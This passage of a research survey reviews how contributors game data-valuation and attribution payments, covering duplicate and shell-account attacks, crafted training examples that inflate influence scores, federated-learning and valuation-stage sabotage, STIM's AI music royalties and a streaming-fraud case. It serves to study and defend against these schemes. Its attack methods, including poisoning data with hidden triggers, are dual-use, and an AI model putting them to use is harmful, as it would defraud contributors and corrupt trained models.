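Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets how sharply it reduces a seller's payment. With λ = 1, two sellers of identical data each receive 1/(2e) of the revenue, or about 18%, instead of half. If seller A adds a copy under a second account, each account's data matches that of two others, and A's two accounts together receive 2/(3e²), or about 9%, roughly half of what A earned before copying.

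Agarwal and colleagues also show how strong any such reduction must be. If f(x) is the fraction of the payment that remains when total similarity is x, then f must satisfy (c + 1)f(x + c) ≤ f(x) when a seller adds c copies. The seller then collects c + 1 payments, so each must shrink to at most 1/(c + 1) of its former size.

This protection can cost honest sellers money. If two of them happen to hold the same data, they receive 37% of the revenue between them, and the rest goes to no seller. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can always pay out all the revenue and still resist copying.

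Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, object to the unpaid revenue and point out that spiteful sellers can still copy their data to hurt other sellers. In the example above, A's copy costs A about half its income but costs B three quarters. If A competes with B elsewhere, it might accept that loss. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) calls the similarity reduction a heuristic and proposes another design, but Falconer and colleagues note that this design requires every seller to have its own prediction problem.

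Falconer and colleagues instead change how the operator values incomplete data. In their market each contribution is a column of measurements, and computing Shapley values requires estimating how well the model would do without some of the columns. Earlier designs inferred the missing columns from those present, so a column could earn credit for information it merely shared with another. Falconer and colleagues calculate what would happen if someone intervened to set the present columns to their values, which breaks the link between present and missing columns. They prove that the resulting payments resist copying, including spiteful copying. Their proof covers regression markets, which predict numbers such as wind power output, and Lee and colleagues caution that this kind of valuation is not always available.

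### Shell companies and payment per data point

Lee and colleagues call splitting a dataset among several nominal owners a "shell company attack". The attack works against methods that treat each owner's whole dataset as one player in the Shapley calculation. These methods are practical for developers because valuing a few hundred owners takes far less computation than valuing millions of data points.

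Under their remedy, the Faithful Group Shapley Value, the operator calculates the Shapley value of every data point before grouping the points by owner, then pays each owner the sum for its points. In the example of the four batches, each batch is worth 3.75, so A gets 7.5 whether it uses one name or two. Lee and colleagues add faithfulness to four standard requirements for Shapley values. Faithfulness means that an owner's payment must not depend on how the other owners group their data. They prove that adding up the individual values is the only method that meets all five requirements.

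This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the method no longer treats reported identities as the players. If the three indispensable parts in Burnat and Davidson's example are the data points, A gets 2/3 whether it uses one name or two. But payment then depends on how the operator defines a data point. If each document counts as one point, an author can get a larger share by cutting a long article into ten short ones.

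Lee and colleagues tested the method on royalties for image generation. They trained Stable Diffusion on 30 logo images from each of four brands, then asked it for new logos and divided the credit among the brands. When they split Google's 30 images into sets of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's, the older method raised both brands' shares substantially. Google and Sprite each received more credit than Vodafone even for logos generated from a request for Vodafone's. The shares under the new method remained stable.

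The way data is grouped can distort its measured value even when nobody is cheating. Lee and colleagues tried seven ways of grouping the records of 442 diabetes patients by sex, age and body mass index. The older method ranked each of the three age groups as the most valuable in at least one grouping, while their own method always ranked the youngest group highest.

The method needs many more evaluations of the model than valuing a few owners does. A faster algorithm keeps the number of evaluations nearly proportional to the number of data points, but each evaluation usually requires training a model, so web-sized collections still need too much computation. Lee and colleagues also leave copying unsolved, because a second copy of a file adds data points that receive their own Shapley values. They suggest removing duplicates first, and note that the Banzhaf value discourages people from copying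 their own data but still rewards someone who contributes only copies of other people's data.

### Quotient semivalues: paying for clusters

Burnat and Davidson's defence deals with copies by merging similar material before valuing it. A semivalue is any score that, like the Shapley and Banzhaf values, takes a weighted average of what a contributor adds to different sets of others. "Quotient" is the mathematical term for treating a group of equivalent things as one. The method has five steps:

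1. The operator compares the submitted items and links any two that appear to be the same material. The evidence can include file fingerprints, similarity scores, licences and timestamps.
2. All items that connect through such links, directly or through other items, form a cluster.
3. The operator replaces each cluster with a standard version, for example by keeping one copy of each repeated item.
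4. A semivalue formula values the clusters as if each were a single contributor.
5. The operator divides each cluster's payment among the accounts that submitted its items.

In the opening example, A's file, its copy and B's file form one cluster worth 6, and C's data forms another worth 4. If the operator divides the 6 equally among the three accounts, A again gets 4 and B gets 2, so the original problem returns. Dividing it by how many distinct items each account supplied avoids this only if the operator can decide who owns the single remaining copy. When three accounts hold the same file, the operator can't tell from the data whether two people own them or three.

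Burnat and Davidson prove that a contributor gains nothing from manipulation if the manipulation leaves the clusters and their standard versions unchanged, and if the contributor's combined share of each cluster doesn't depend on how many names it uses. When these conditions fail, the gain is at most the sum of the extra share the contributor gets within clusters by using multiple names, the value of copies that fall into new clusters, any shift in the values of existing clusters, and estimation error.

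An operator could also combine this approach with the method of Lee and colleagues by first merging copies into clusters, then paying each owner the sum of the Shapley values of the clusters it owns. Merging would address duplicates, and summing would address attempts to regroup the same material. The operator would still need a rule for dividing the payment when a cluster has several owners.

### DataMarket-Gym

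Burnat and Davidson tested these mechanisms in DataMarket-Gym, a simulated data market with a library of attacks. In the main experiment, eight contributors each hold 60 artificial examples from four categories, and the operator trains a simple classifier and measures its accuracy. One contributor cheats, and the manipulation gain is that contributor's total payment divided by what it would have earned honestly. A gain of 1 means cheating made no difference to its payment. The results are averages over 50 runs. Similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two items' lists of features point in the same direction.

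| Attack | Shapley value per account | Raw Banzhaf value per account | Clusters, similarity of at least 0.99 | Clusters, true owners known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into three, no shared items | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact duplicates under two names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-duplicates under two names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Some labels made wrong | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

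Clustering by similarity turned a 74% profit from duplicates into a small loss, and worked as well as clustering with perfect knowledge of who owned what. It did not reduce the gain from splitting a dataset into parts with no shared items. Under a flat fee per example, splitting gained nothing, but duplicates raised the payment by 77%.

Mislabeling data, the only poisoning attack in the table, reduced the attacker's payment under Data Shapley by 43%, with or without clustering. The operator still paid more than half of what it would have paid for honest data. The attack only makes the classifier less accurate, which an accuracy-based score can detect. Burnat and Davidson's guarantees do not cover poisoning.

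They repeated the near-duplicate attack on photographs (CIFAR-10) and news articles (AG News), with four contributors holding 50 items each. Under ordinary Data Shapley, the gain was only 1.07 for the photographs but 1.72 for the articles. Clustering by true owner reduced both to 1.00. With similarity scores, a threshold of 0.90 or higher worked for the photographs, but the articles needed 0.90 or lower. At 0.95 and above, the gain for the articles was as high as 1.78.

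The reversal occurs because software represents photographs and articles differently. Burnat and Davidson made near-duplicates by adding the same amount of random noise to each item's list of features. The photographs' features are much larger numbers, so the noise hardly mattered and the copies remained 0.9998 similar to the originals. For the articles, similarity fell to about 0.92, below a threshold of 0.95. An attacker who knows the threshold can presumably make copies just different enough to fall below it.

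A threshold can also be too low. Items from honest contributors then link up in chains, each similar enough to the next, until most contributors fall into one cluster. Burnat and Davidson developed a way to predict the safe range of thresholds and tested it on a new set of photographs, STL-10. The results fit their predicted minimum of 0.78, since the gain was 1.70 at a threshold of 0.75 and about 1.00 from 0.80 upwards. But near-duplicates had gained nothing on this dataset even under ordinary Data Shapley. The test therefore confirms that a low threshold creates an opportunity to cheat, but it is no evidence that the predicted range stops a profitable attack on new material. Better evidence comes from a set of film reviews, where thresholds from 0.78 to 0.90 reduced the gain to 1.01, from 1.90 without the defence, although Burnat and Davidson had used the same reviews to calibrate their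 method.

### What clustering cannot fix

Comparing items will not reveal that a dataset has been split between accounts if the parts have nothing in common. The operator has to link the accounts through payment details, behaviour, licences or identity checks, which reduces contributors' privacy somewhat. Lowering the similarity threshold to catch such splits makes splitting more profitable. At 0.85, the gain from a three-way split rose to 1.84, compared with 1.60 with no defence.

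Wrong merges cause this damage. When the operator puts two unrelated contributors in one cluster and divides the payment equally among accounts, a cheat with two accounts takes two thirds of a sum that the honest contributor partly earned. Burnat and Davidson started from the correct clusters and added random errors. Wrongly linking 40% of the pairs of items from different contributors raised the gain from near-duplicates to 2.46, compared with 1.71 under undefended Data Shapley. Missing 40% of the true links raised it only to 1.13. An operator who is unsure whether to link items should therefore lean towards leaving them separate. Dividing payments by the number of distinct items reduced the gain from 1.80 to 1.38 when 20% of the pairs from different contributors were wrongly linked.

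The experiments are small and test only a fixed list of attacks, so a determined cheat might find better ones. Clustering saves computation only when it greatly reduces the number of units to value. When most items in a collection are unique, valuing the clusters can take much more computation than valuing the contributors. Even a single run with eight contributors, each supplying 100 news articles, took 2 hours and 19 minutes.

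Finally, the guarantees apply to payments, and Burnat and Davidson did not train and test a final model. If a contributor submits ten copies of an article, the operator can merge them and pay for one, but the article still counts ten times in the model if the developer trains on the raw submissions. In that case, the defence does not stop someone who wants to influence the model and doesn't care about the fee. To prevent this, the developer must use the merged data for training as well as payment, or reduce the weight of each copy so that the cluster's total influence stays fixed.

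## Crafted data that raises its own attribution score

Besides splitting or copying a dataset, which leaves its content unchanged, a contributor can alter the content or swap in different data while the developer is computing the scores. Researchers have made both methods work in experiments, but not in a real payment scheme.

### Small changes to genuine examples

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied a developer that periodically retrains its model on mostly the same data, so a dishonest contributor can use what they learn in one round to cheat in the next. For each example in a test set, the developer pays a fixed amount for each of the 100 most influential training examples and nothing for the rest, because small scores are too unreliable.

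The contributor cannot see other people's data, the test set, the model's parameters or anyone's scores. It also has to start from real examples and change them only slightly, because a developer would notice crude fakes. The two attacks differ in what else the contributor knows.

- For the Shadow Attack, it knows what kind of data the developer uses and how the developer trains. It trains 50 imitation ("shadow") models on similar data plus the examples it plans to submit, then adjusts those examples in small steps to raise their scores on the imitations.
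- For the Outlier Attack, it only needs to query the developer's current model. It alters each example until the model is less confident of the correct label, and leaves the label itself alone.

In the image tests below, the contributor supplied 100 of 11,000 training examples. The figures are its share of all payments.

| Model, data and scoring method | Honest | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
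|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits, influence functions | 0.98% | 4.77% | 6.31% |
| Small neural network, handwritten digits, TRAK | 1.12% | 4.67% | 6.68% |
| ResNet-18, photographs, TRAK | 0.95% | 2.13% | 1.76% |
| NanoGPT, Shakespeare, TRAK | 0.35% | not tried | 0.92% |

Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the share for the two models trained on digits and raised it only to 1.25% for ResNet-18. Data Shapley was no safer in a smaller test, where the Shadow Attack raised a contributor's share from 1.5% to 4.4% and the Outlier Attack raised it from 1.1% to 2.2%.

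The changes to the images are barely visible. One photograph ranked in the top 100 for one test example before the Shadow Attack and for 38 afterwards. The text attack is cruder. It replaces the 15 most important characters in a passage, and a spelling filter would presumably catch many of the altered passages.

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacks when the developer paid only for test examples that the model gets right, and when the developer trained on cropped or distorted copies of the images as well as the originals. In each case, the attacks still multiplied the contributor's share by between two and eight. The extra payment was clearly unearned, because the unaltered images would have earned far less. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the resulting models, so it is unclear whether the altered images made them worse.

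### Why badly fitted examples score well

An influence score depends partly on the size of the training example's gradient, which reflects how much training on that example again would change the model. The gradient is small for examples the model already predicts well and large for those it predicts badly.

TRAK's formula contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's correct label. If a small alteration lowers p from 0.99 to 0.60, the factor rises fortyfold, from 0.01 to 0.40. The rest of the formula changes too, so the score may not rise as much.

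The gradient must also point in a helpful direction. A mislabelled example fits badly too, but it tends to push the model the wrong way, and mislabelling reduced the cheat's payment in Burnat and Davidson's simulated market. A slightly distorted picture of a seven that is still labelled "seven" pushes the model in roughly the right direction, but harder than an undistorted picture would.

Paying the top 100 adds to the problem. A highly influential example may help the model on some test examples and hurt it on others, but this rule pays for the help without deducting anything for the harm.

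The contributor has to craft its data using the old model, but the developer will score it on the new one. Wang and colleagues prove that this difference matters little when the dataset is large, because changing one of n examples shifts the influence scores by an amount of order 1/n. Their proof covers models whose training loss curves upwards everywhere and so has a single lowest point. Neural networks don't meet that condition, so the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

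High scores for unusual examples are often deserved. A hospital with the only records of a rare disease has data that the current model fits poorly and that could improve it a great deal. Statisticians in the 1970s used influence functions to find outliers that needed a closer look, but a scheme that pays automatically based on the score skips that review.

### Manufactured examples in federated learning

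In federated learning, contributors train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends everyone the current model, each contributor trains it briefly on its own data and sends back the parameter changes, and the server averages the changes and repeats the process. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MELLODDY, a drug discovery project in which competing pharmaceutical companies trained models together. Rivals in such a project have an interest in how it divides the credit.

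*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* simulated ten contributors, each with about 3,000 images from only some of the categories, and let the one with the lowest Shapley value cheat. This contributor sees the shared model in every round and knows roughly how the server scores contributions, but cannot see the others' data. It uses a ready-made image generator to produce examples of the categories it lacks. It then tunes the generator's input so that training on these images would move the model in the same direction as the previous round did, and by a similar amount. It mixes these images with its real ones and trains as usual.

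Across nine combinations of image dataset and network, the cheating contributor rose from tenth place to between second and seventh. On one dataset of photographs, its share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%. The ranks are more informative than the shares because the scoring method subtracts the lowest value from every contributor's value, which usually leaves the last contributor with zero.

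Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the honest result in six of the nine cases. It fell by 3.6 and 4.4 points in two others and rose by 7.1 in the last. By comparison, deliberately mislabelling images lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points and barely improved the cheat's rank.

How much of this is cheating is debatable, since examples of missing categories can help the shared model. But the server could have run the same generator itself. The contributor cheats by collecting money for data it neither owns nor had to gather.

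The paper's threat model assumes that the cheating contributor works only from changes in the shared model, but its full algorithm refers to the median of the honest contributors' updates, which a contributor would not normally see. This inconsistency affects how realistic the attack is. A simpler version, in which the cheat points its update in the reference direction, moved a contributor from last place to seventh, compared with fourth for the full method. Contributors who already ranked near the top gained little from either version.

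The Shadow and Outlier Attacks worked less well in this setting, where local training and averaging dilute the effect of individual examples. They moved the last-placed contributor up to sixth and eighth place, respectively. A standard defence that discards updates far from the rest caught the cheating contributor in at most 2% of rounds, compared with the 10% expected from picking a contributor at random.

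Pejo and colleagues designed one attack that raises the attacker's own score and another that lowers a chosen rival's. They report that both work across several datasets and scoring methods. But a surprising score is weak evidence of cheating, because they also found that changing how the server combines updates can shift the scores substantially even when everyone is honest.

### Sabotage during valuation

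A contributor can also train honestly, then cheat when the server scores its data. To calculate Shapley values in federated learning, the server may ask contributors to train again on many subsets of their data. The data never leaves its owners, so the server cannot check what they use. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* that a contributor can exploit this knowing only the scoring formula and which subset the server is asking about.

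Suppose A holds two blocks of data, a₁ and a₂, and B holds one, b. A model is worth 40 with any one block, 60 with any two and 70 with all three. Each block's Shapley value is a third of 70, so A should receive 46.7 and B 23.3. Written out in terms of the models that the server has to evaluate, A's total is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{2}{3}V(a_1,a_2,b) + \tfrac{1}{3}V(a_1,a_2) + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[V(a_1)+V(a_2)\big] - \tfrac{1}{6}\big[V(a_1,b)+V(a_2,b)\big] - \tfrac{1}{3}V(b)$$

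A can raise its total by lowering the worth of the models that have minus signs. When the server requests a model trained on a₁ and b, a bad result makes a₂ look indispensable. If A supplies garbage data for this request and for the one that uses a₂ and b, both models become worthless and A's total rises by 20. When the server requests a model trained on a₁ alone or a₂ alone, A can secretly use both blocks, which adds another 6.7. A's share is now 73.3, more than the whole model is worth, and B's is −3.3.

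Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on apartment listings, bank marketing records and health records, with three contributors and 11 or 12 blocks of data. The table shows how much the cheating contributor's score rose when contributors held different records, different features of the same records, or a mixture. Beta Shapley is a variant of the Shapley value that weights large and small sets differently.

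| Scoring method | Different records | Different features | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Banzhaf value | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Beta Shapley | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The leave-one-out percentages are so large because the honest scores were close to zero. In the first column, the cheat's score rose from about 0.004 to about 2. The Banzhaf value, which removes the profit from a second account, did worse than Data Shapley in two of the three settings.

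Training ended before valuation began, so the attack doesn't damage the finished model, but it can harm the next one if the server uses the scores to choose training data. When contributors held different records, a model trained on the two blocks with the highest Shapley values was 89.9% accurate without the attack and 83.5% accurate with it. When the server chose eight blocks, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and in some of the other settings it didn't fall at all.

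### Truth-Shapley

The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, Truth-Shapley, first values contributors using only models trained on their complete datasets, then divides each contributor's total among its own blocks. In the example, A's total is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(a_1,a_2) + V(a_1,a_2,b) - V(b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(60+70-40) = 45$$

and B receives 25. A takes no part in training the model on b alone, and the full model already exists. It can influence only the first term, which has a plus sign, so its best plan is to train the best model it can. The zeros in the table follow directly from this design. The method cost little accuracy when the server used it to choose data without any attack: eight blocks gave 92.5%, compared with 93.4% under Data Shapley.

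The proof assumes that each contributor believes the data it used in the original training is the best it has. A contributor that later finds or generates better data will want to use it during valuation. More seriously, the guarantee only concerns differences between the training data and the valuation data, so a contributor that put manufactured images into the original training, as in the federated attack above, can repeat them during valuation and count as honest.

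Truth-Shapley also conflicts with the remedy for shell companies proposed by Lee and colleagues. If A registers its two blocks under separate names, it receives 46.7 instead of 45. Lee and colleagues prevent this by adding up the values of the individual pieces, but that is the total that A inflated to 73.3. An operator that holds all the data can safely add up these values, since nobody can swap data during valuation. If contributors keep their own data, Truth-Shapley with identity checks is the better choice.

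### Scoring data against a hidden validation set

Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, try to make honesty pay when contributors first submit their data. Their method works for Bayesian models, which assign a probability to every possible setting of the parameters. The model starts with a prior, its probabilities before seeing any data, and updates them as data arrives. A trusted mediator keeps a validation set T that no contributor has seen, and values a dataset D by how much more probable D makes it:

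$$V(D) = \log p(T \mid D) - \log p(T)$$

Logarithmic scoring rewards honest forecasts. Suppose a hospital's records imply a 70% chance that a type of patient has heart disease. If the model forecasts 70%, the hospital expects an average log score of 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3, or −0.61. If the hospital tampers with its records so that the model forecasts 90%, the expected score falls to −0.76, because the model is confidently wrong too often. Submitting the same records three times has a similar effect, because the model treats the copies as new evidence and becomes overconfident.

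Scoring data by validation accuracy gives weaker protection. A contributor can alter its data, even to plant a hidden trigger, without lowering its score as long as the model's most likely answers on the validation set stay the same.

Sim and colleagues then compute Shapley values, or similar averages, from V, so contributors earn less if their data duplicates other people's. They prove that if everyone else is honest, each contributor maximises its expected payment by submitting data that accurately reflects what it knows. The contributor can still clean up this data or sensibly extend it, for example with mirror images of photographs. Under Data Shapley, no other stable arrangement gives the group a higher expected total payment, so contributors have little reason to coordinate on a dishonest one.

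The guarantee depends on several conditions, and the paper is unusually open about what happens without them.

| Condition | What can happen when it fails |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the validation set | Contributors discard whatever does not help on it |
| The validation set fits the agreed model and prior | With a noisy set, submitting half one's data, or noisy data, can pay more |
| The other contributors are honest | When another contributor's data has many errors, tripling one's own can pay by outweighing them |
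| Each contributor uses one name | Extra names can raise the total |
| The mediator is honest | It can alter the validation set or favour an accomplice |
| The budget covers every payment | Above a cap, honest and tripled data earn the same |

The mediator could avoid the last problem by scaling down all the payments, but the proof holds only if it sets the scale before seeing any data. If the mediator has no validation set, it can hold back part of each contributor's data and use that part to test the other contributors' data. Honesty paid best when the mediator held back a quarter of the data, but when it held back half, tripling the data paid better than honesty on one simulated dataset, perhaps because the copies made up for what the mediator had removed.

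In tests with three contributors, honest submission generally beat five alternatives, such as adding noise or false labels. A test with six contributors and images of blood cells was less clear. Tripled data earned 1.167 and honest data 1.160. That difference was smaller than the variation between runs, so duplication brought no clear gain but also no visible penalty.

### Contributors who overstate their costs

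A contributor can submit genuine data and still lie about what it cost to collect, or how much privacy they give up by sharing it. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, model a platform that asks sellers for their costs and then buys the mix of data with the greatest benefit minus reported costs. In a simulated market with one buyer and three sellers, a seller whose true cost was 5 did best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Data Shapley.

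A seller profits from overstating because the platform then buys less data from it and, typically, more from the others. The seller's own costs fall, but its leave-one-out payment still reflects the buyer's whole improvement, including the part that comes from the extra data the others supply at their own expense.

One solution is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, a generalisation of the second-price auction, which subtracts those extra costs. Another is the Myerson payment. If f(c) is the amount of data the platform buys when a seller reports cost c, the seller receives

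$$c\,f(c) + \int_c^{\infty} f(u)\,du$$

Suppose the platform will buy one dataset at any reported cost up to 10. A seller who reports 5 receives that 5 plus 5 from the integral, and one who reports 8 receives 8 plus 2. Both get 10, so exaggerating the cost gains nothing, and a report above 10 loses the sale. Fan and colleagues prove that no smaller payment can keep sellers both honest and willing to take part. The two payments are identical when nothing restricts how the platform can mix the data.

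Both require the platform to know how much each dataset improves the buyer's model. If buyers keep that private, no rule can guarantee honesty, voluntary participation, no outside subsidy and the best possible trades all at once, and guaranteeing the first three can make the trades arbitrarily bad. This case is more realistic, because developers rarely publish how a dataset affected their models. The payments also treat the data as fixed, so a seller who reports its costs honestly can still submit images crafted with the Shadow Attack.

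### From small classifiers to large language models

The Shadow and Outlier Attacks exploit a weakness that probably carries over to large language models, because the attribution methods that scale to them also compare gradients. It is far less certain how much a contributor could gain by cheating, because the only language model in these experiments, NanoGPT, has four layers and processes 64 characters at a time.

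The gains did not shrink as the datasets grew. With 14,116 passages of Shakespeare instead of 6,274, the Outlier Attack raised the cheating contributor's share from 0.29% to 2.14%. With 60,000 photographs, the Shadow Attack raised the share of 100 altered photographs from 0.09% to 1.81%. But even these datasets are tiny compared with the text used to train a commercial model.

Attacking a commercial model would also be harder in some ways. The Outlier Attack requires the probability that the model assigns to each piece of text, which may not be available from a chatbot. A contributor could practise on an openly released model, and in the image tests a smaller network was an adequate substitute. Shadow models with the ResNet-9 design raised the share under ResNet-18 to 1.96%, compared with 2.13% when the shadow models also used ResNet-18. These studies did not test such a substitution between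 language models. A developer could respond by comparing only the directions of gradients, not their sizes. That would remove the main advantage of badly fitted examples, but the Shadow Attack can also adjust direction.

The federated attacks matter more for groups of hospitals, banks or drug companies than for developers of large language models. These developers mostly gather their data centrally and cannot practically retrain for every subset of contributors, so contributors have no valuation stage to sabotage.

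The guarantees of honesty apply least well to large language models. These models already produce the log probabilities that the method of Sim and colleagues needs, but its proof covers only models that update a prior by the rules of probability, which ordinary training doesn't do. The method is also slow, taking an hour to value three contributors even for a Bayesian network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Contributors can also learn something about the hidden validation set from each round of payments. A developer could sensibly replace the set every round and score log probability instead of accuracy, but neither precaution comes with a proof for a large language model.

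## AI music royalties shared out by influence

Researchers have attacked attribution scores only in experiments, but the music industry is preparing to use them to pay people. In September 2025 the Swedish rights society STIM, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, launched an AI licence that ties part of their pay to each song's influence on a model's output. *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of rights societies, projects that AI-generated music could earn close to $17 billion a year by 2028.

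### How STIM's licence divides the money

The licence lets an AI company train a model on songs and lets the company's users generate music with it. The first to sign was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up for making AI-generated songs (Desmarais, Euronews, 2025). Licensees owe money for the generated music as well as for the training because, STIM argues, the original songs contribute value each time the service produces a new one.

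STIM splits the training money equally among all the works in the licence. It divides the output money by attribution, so a song earns more if it had more influence on the generated music. When attribution isn't reliable, STIM divides the output money according to how the company used each work in training.

Suppose the licence covers 1,000 songs and a company pays 100,000 kronor for training and another 100,000 for outputs. Every song earns 100 kronor from training. A song that receives 2% of the credit for the outputs earns another 2,000 kronor, while one that receives no credit earns nothing more. The attribution score therefore determines most of the difference between songs.

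STIM's *License for AI services* requires the AI company to get that score from a provider STIM has approved, which must report which recordings and works influenced the output and by how much. STIM's preferred provider is a start-up called Sureel, whose method is proprietary. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, an explainer that draws on a Sureel patent, describes software that learns a set of numbers for each song during training and later uses them to estimate the song's percentage influence on an output. Because developers have to build the software into training, it cannot measure influence on the outputs of models that Suno and Udio, two well-known music generators, trained without it.

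STIM itself calls attribution "relatively new and untested". At first it requires analyses every month, partly to find out how well the technology works.

Two other terms affect the scope for gaming. A company needs a new licence whenever it retrains the model or trains it further. It must also label its output as AI-generated and prevent that output from reducing the royalty pool for conventional music.

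### A small start

The licence has so far covered a small, selected catalogue. According to STIM's *What should I do if I want my music to be included*, it is limited to rights holders whom the society has specifically consulted. STIM says the licence began with recordings from Cora Music, a subsidiary that licenses music to video makers. STIM's members have since voted for a separate category of AI rights, which took effect on 1 June 2026. STIM can now include a work in future AI licences only if its creator has approved that particular work (STIM, 2026).

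No payout under the licence appears to be public. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* found no concrete examples, and STIM's 2025 annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, mentions only "a first customer". The income statement doesn't list AI revenue separately.

In Canada, attribution is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 SOCAN (2026), the country's largest music rights society, named the Canadian company Musical AI an approved technology partner. Musical AI's software separately assesses the influence of recordings and of the compositions behind them. SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators* describes a pilot that will use publicly available AI-generated songs to test whether the results are accurate enough to base payments on. This is a hard test, because a tool given only a finished song can measure its resemblance to other songs but cannot observe which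 of them influenced the model.

Warner Music Group, one of the three largest music companies, agreed in June 2026 to buy Sureel, STIM's preferred provider. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*, Sureel will continue as a standalone platform serving the wider industry. CISAC's launch statement had described the mandatory attribution as "neutral, third-party" technology, but Warner owns a large catalogue and so has an interest in how an attribution service divides royalties.

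### Pastiche and padded catalogues

Splitting the training money equally among works rewards people for registering more of them. In the example above, a songwriter with 10 of the 1,000 songs earns 1,000 kronor from training. If the songwriter adds 90 short pieces made in an afternoon, their 100 of 1,090 works earn about 9,170 kronor, and the whole increase comes out of other people's shares. In practice the developer might bear some of the cost, since the number of works helps determine the fee, and would then have a reason to refuse filler.

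Paying by influence removes the reward for filler that has no influence, but it encourages imitation. Suppose one song receives most of the credit when users ask for sad piano ballads. A rival writes several pastiches of it and gets them included in the licensed training data. The model now learns the style from all of these songs, and an attribution method that compares gradients will probably find that they push the model in similar directions. If the method divides the credit evenly, one pastiche takes half of the original's royalty, and nine take 90%. Copying a dataset has the same effect under Data Shapley, but a duplicate filter can catch copies more easily than a new recording of a new tune.

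A stricter filter would catch honest songwriters too. Musicians in a genre have always borrowed from one another, and a pastiche may differ from an ordinary song in the same style mostly in the writer's motive. Merging similar songs into clusters before paying royalties would risk the same mistake, and wrong merges made cheating more profitable in Burnat and Davidson's simulations.

If royalties on AI outputs depend on how often songs are generated or played, a songwriter could also inflate their share by having automated accounts request music in the style of their own work and then play the results. This requires no change to the training data and could work even if attribution were perfectly accurate, because the songwriter's music really would have influenced those outputs.

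STIM's main protection at present is its control over which works enter the licence, which will weaken as the catalogue grows. According to the annual report, registration relies largely on members' own statements, including that a human made the work, although STIM looks more closely when something raises doubts. Contributors also get little feedback, because they can add songs to a model only when a company trains a new version. They cannot adjust a song daily and watch its score, as site owners could with search rankings.

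Nobody has yet reported contributors gaming attribution royalties. This is weak evidence that the system is safe, because few people have had the opportunity and the rewards so far are small or nonexistent. Ordinary streaming is a better guide to what could happen when the sums are larger.

### The Michael Smith case

Most streaming services pool their music revenue each month and divide it according to each rights holder's share of total streams. Suppose the pool is $1 million and listeners play 100 million songs, so each stream earns one cent. If somebody adds a million fake streams, the pool doesn't grow, so each stream earns 0.99 cents and the fraudster collects about $9,900 that would otherwise have gone to other musicians.

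Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, did this on a large scale between 2017 and 2024. He used AI to create hundreds of thousands of tracks. According to prosecutors, as reported by The Washington Times (2026), he made so many because services would have noticed unusually heavy streaming of a single song. He played the tracks through as many as 10,000 automated accounts at once. The Record reported that he bought email addresses in bulk, paid people to register the accounts, and routed the traffic through virtual private networks to make it look like ordinary listening.

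Prosecutors charged Smith in 2024. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, the amount prosecutors said he had obtained (Curcio, 2026, *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case*). On 6 October a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, 2026, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*). Prosecutors had sought closer to four years. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, calls Smith's conviction the first of a streaming fraudster in the United States, though Denmark had already convicted one.

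Cooke notes that some of the services spotted suspicious activity and questioned Smith, who lied to them. The scheme still ran for about seven years, longer than many search spam sites survive. His lawyers argued that it hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters, which prosecutors and industry groups disputed. Under a shared pool, some money must come from other rights holders, but the loss to each can be too small to notice, so complaints from victims are an unreliable way to detect this kind of fraud.

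AI has since made it much cheaper to flood a catalogue. Deezer, a French streaming service, received about 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day in January 2026, or 39% of all new tracks, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. AI-generated tracks made up only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reported that by spring 2026 AI-generated tracks made up about 44% of uploads but still less than 3% of listening.

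These are Deezer's own estimates, and they imply that AI-generated tracks accounted for at most about a third of the fraudulent streams. Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and withholds payment for streams it considers fraudulent, which removes the profit from fraud without a court case.

Smith needed songs that could earn royalties and a way to control how often they were played. If a music generator's outputs earned money according to how much they were used, that usage count could be manipulated in the same way. Smith's songs did not have to be good, but someone gaming attribution would need a song that influences the model, either through pastiche or through the kinds of crafted data that Wang and colleagues tested on images and text. That would make cheating harder, although AI can also write pastiche.

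### How a developer can shrink the authors' share

Developers, like contributors, have a reason to game royalties. A developer that pays for influence saves money if its model relies on a song or book but the influence score credits something else.

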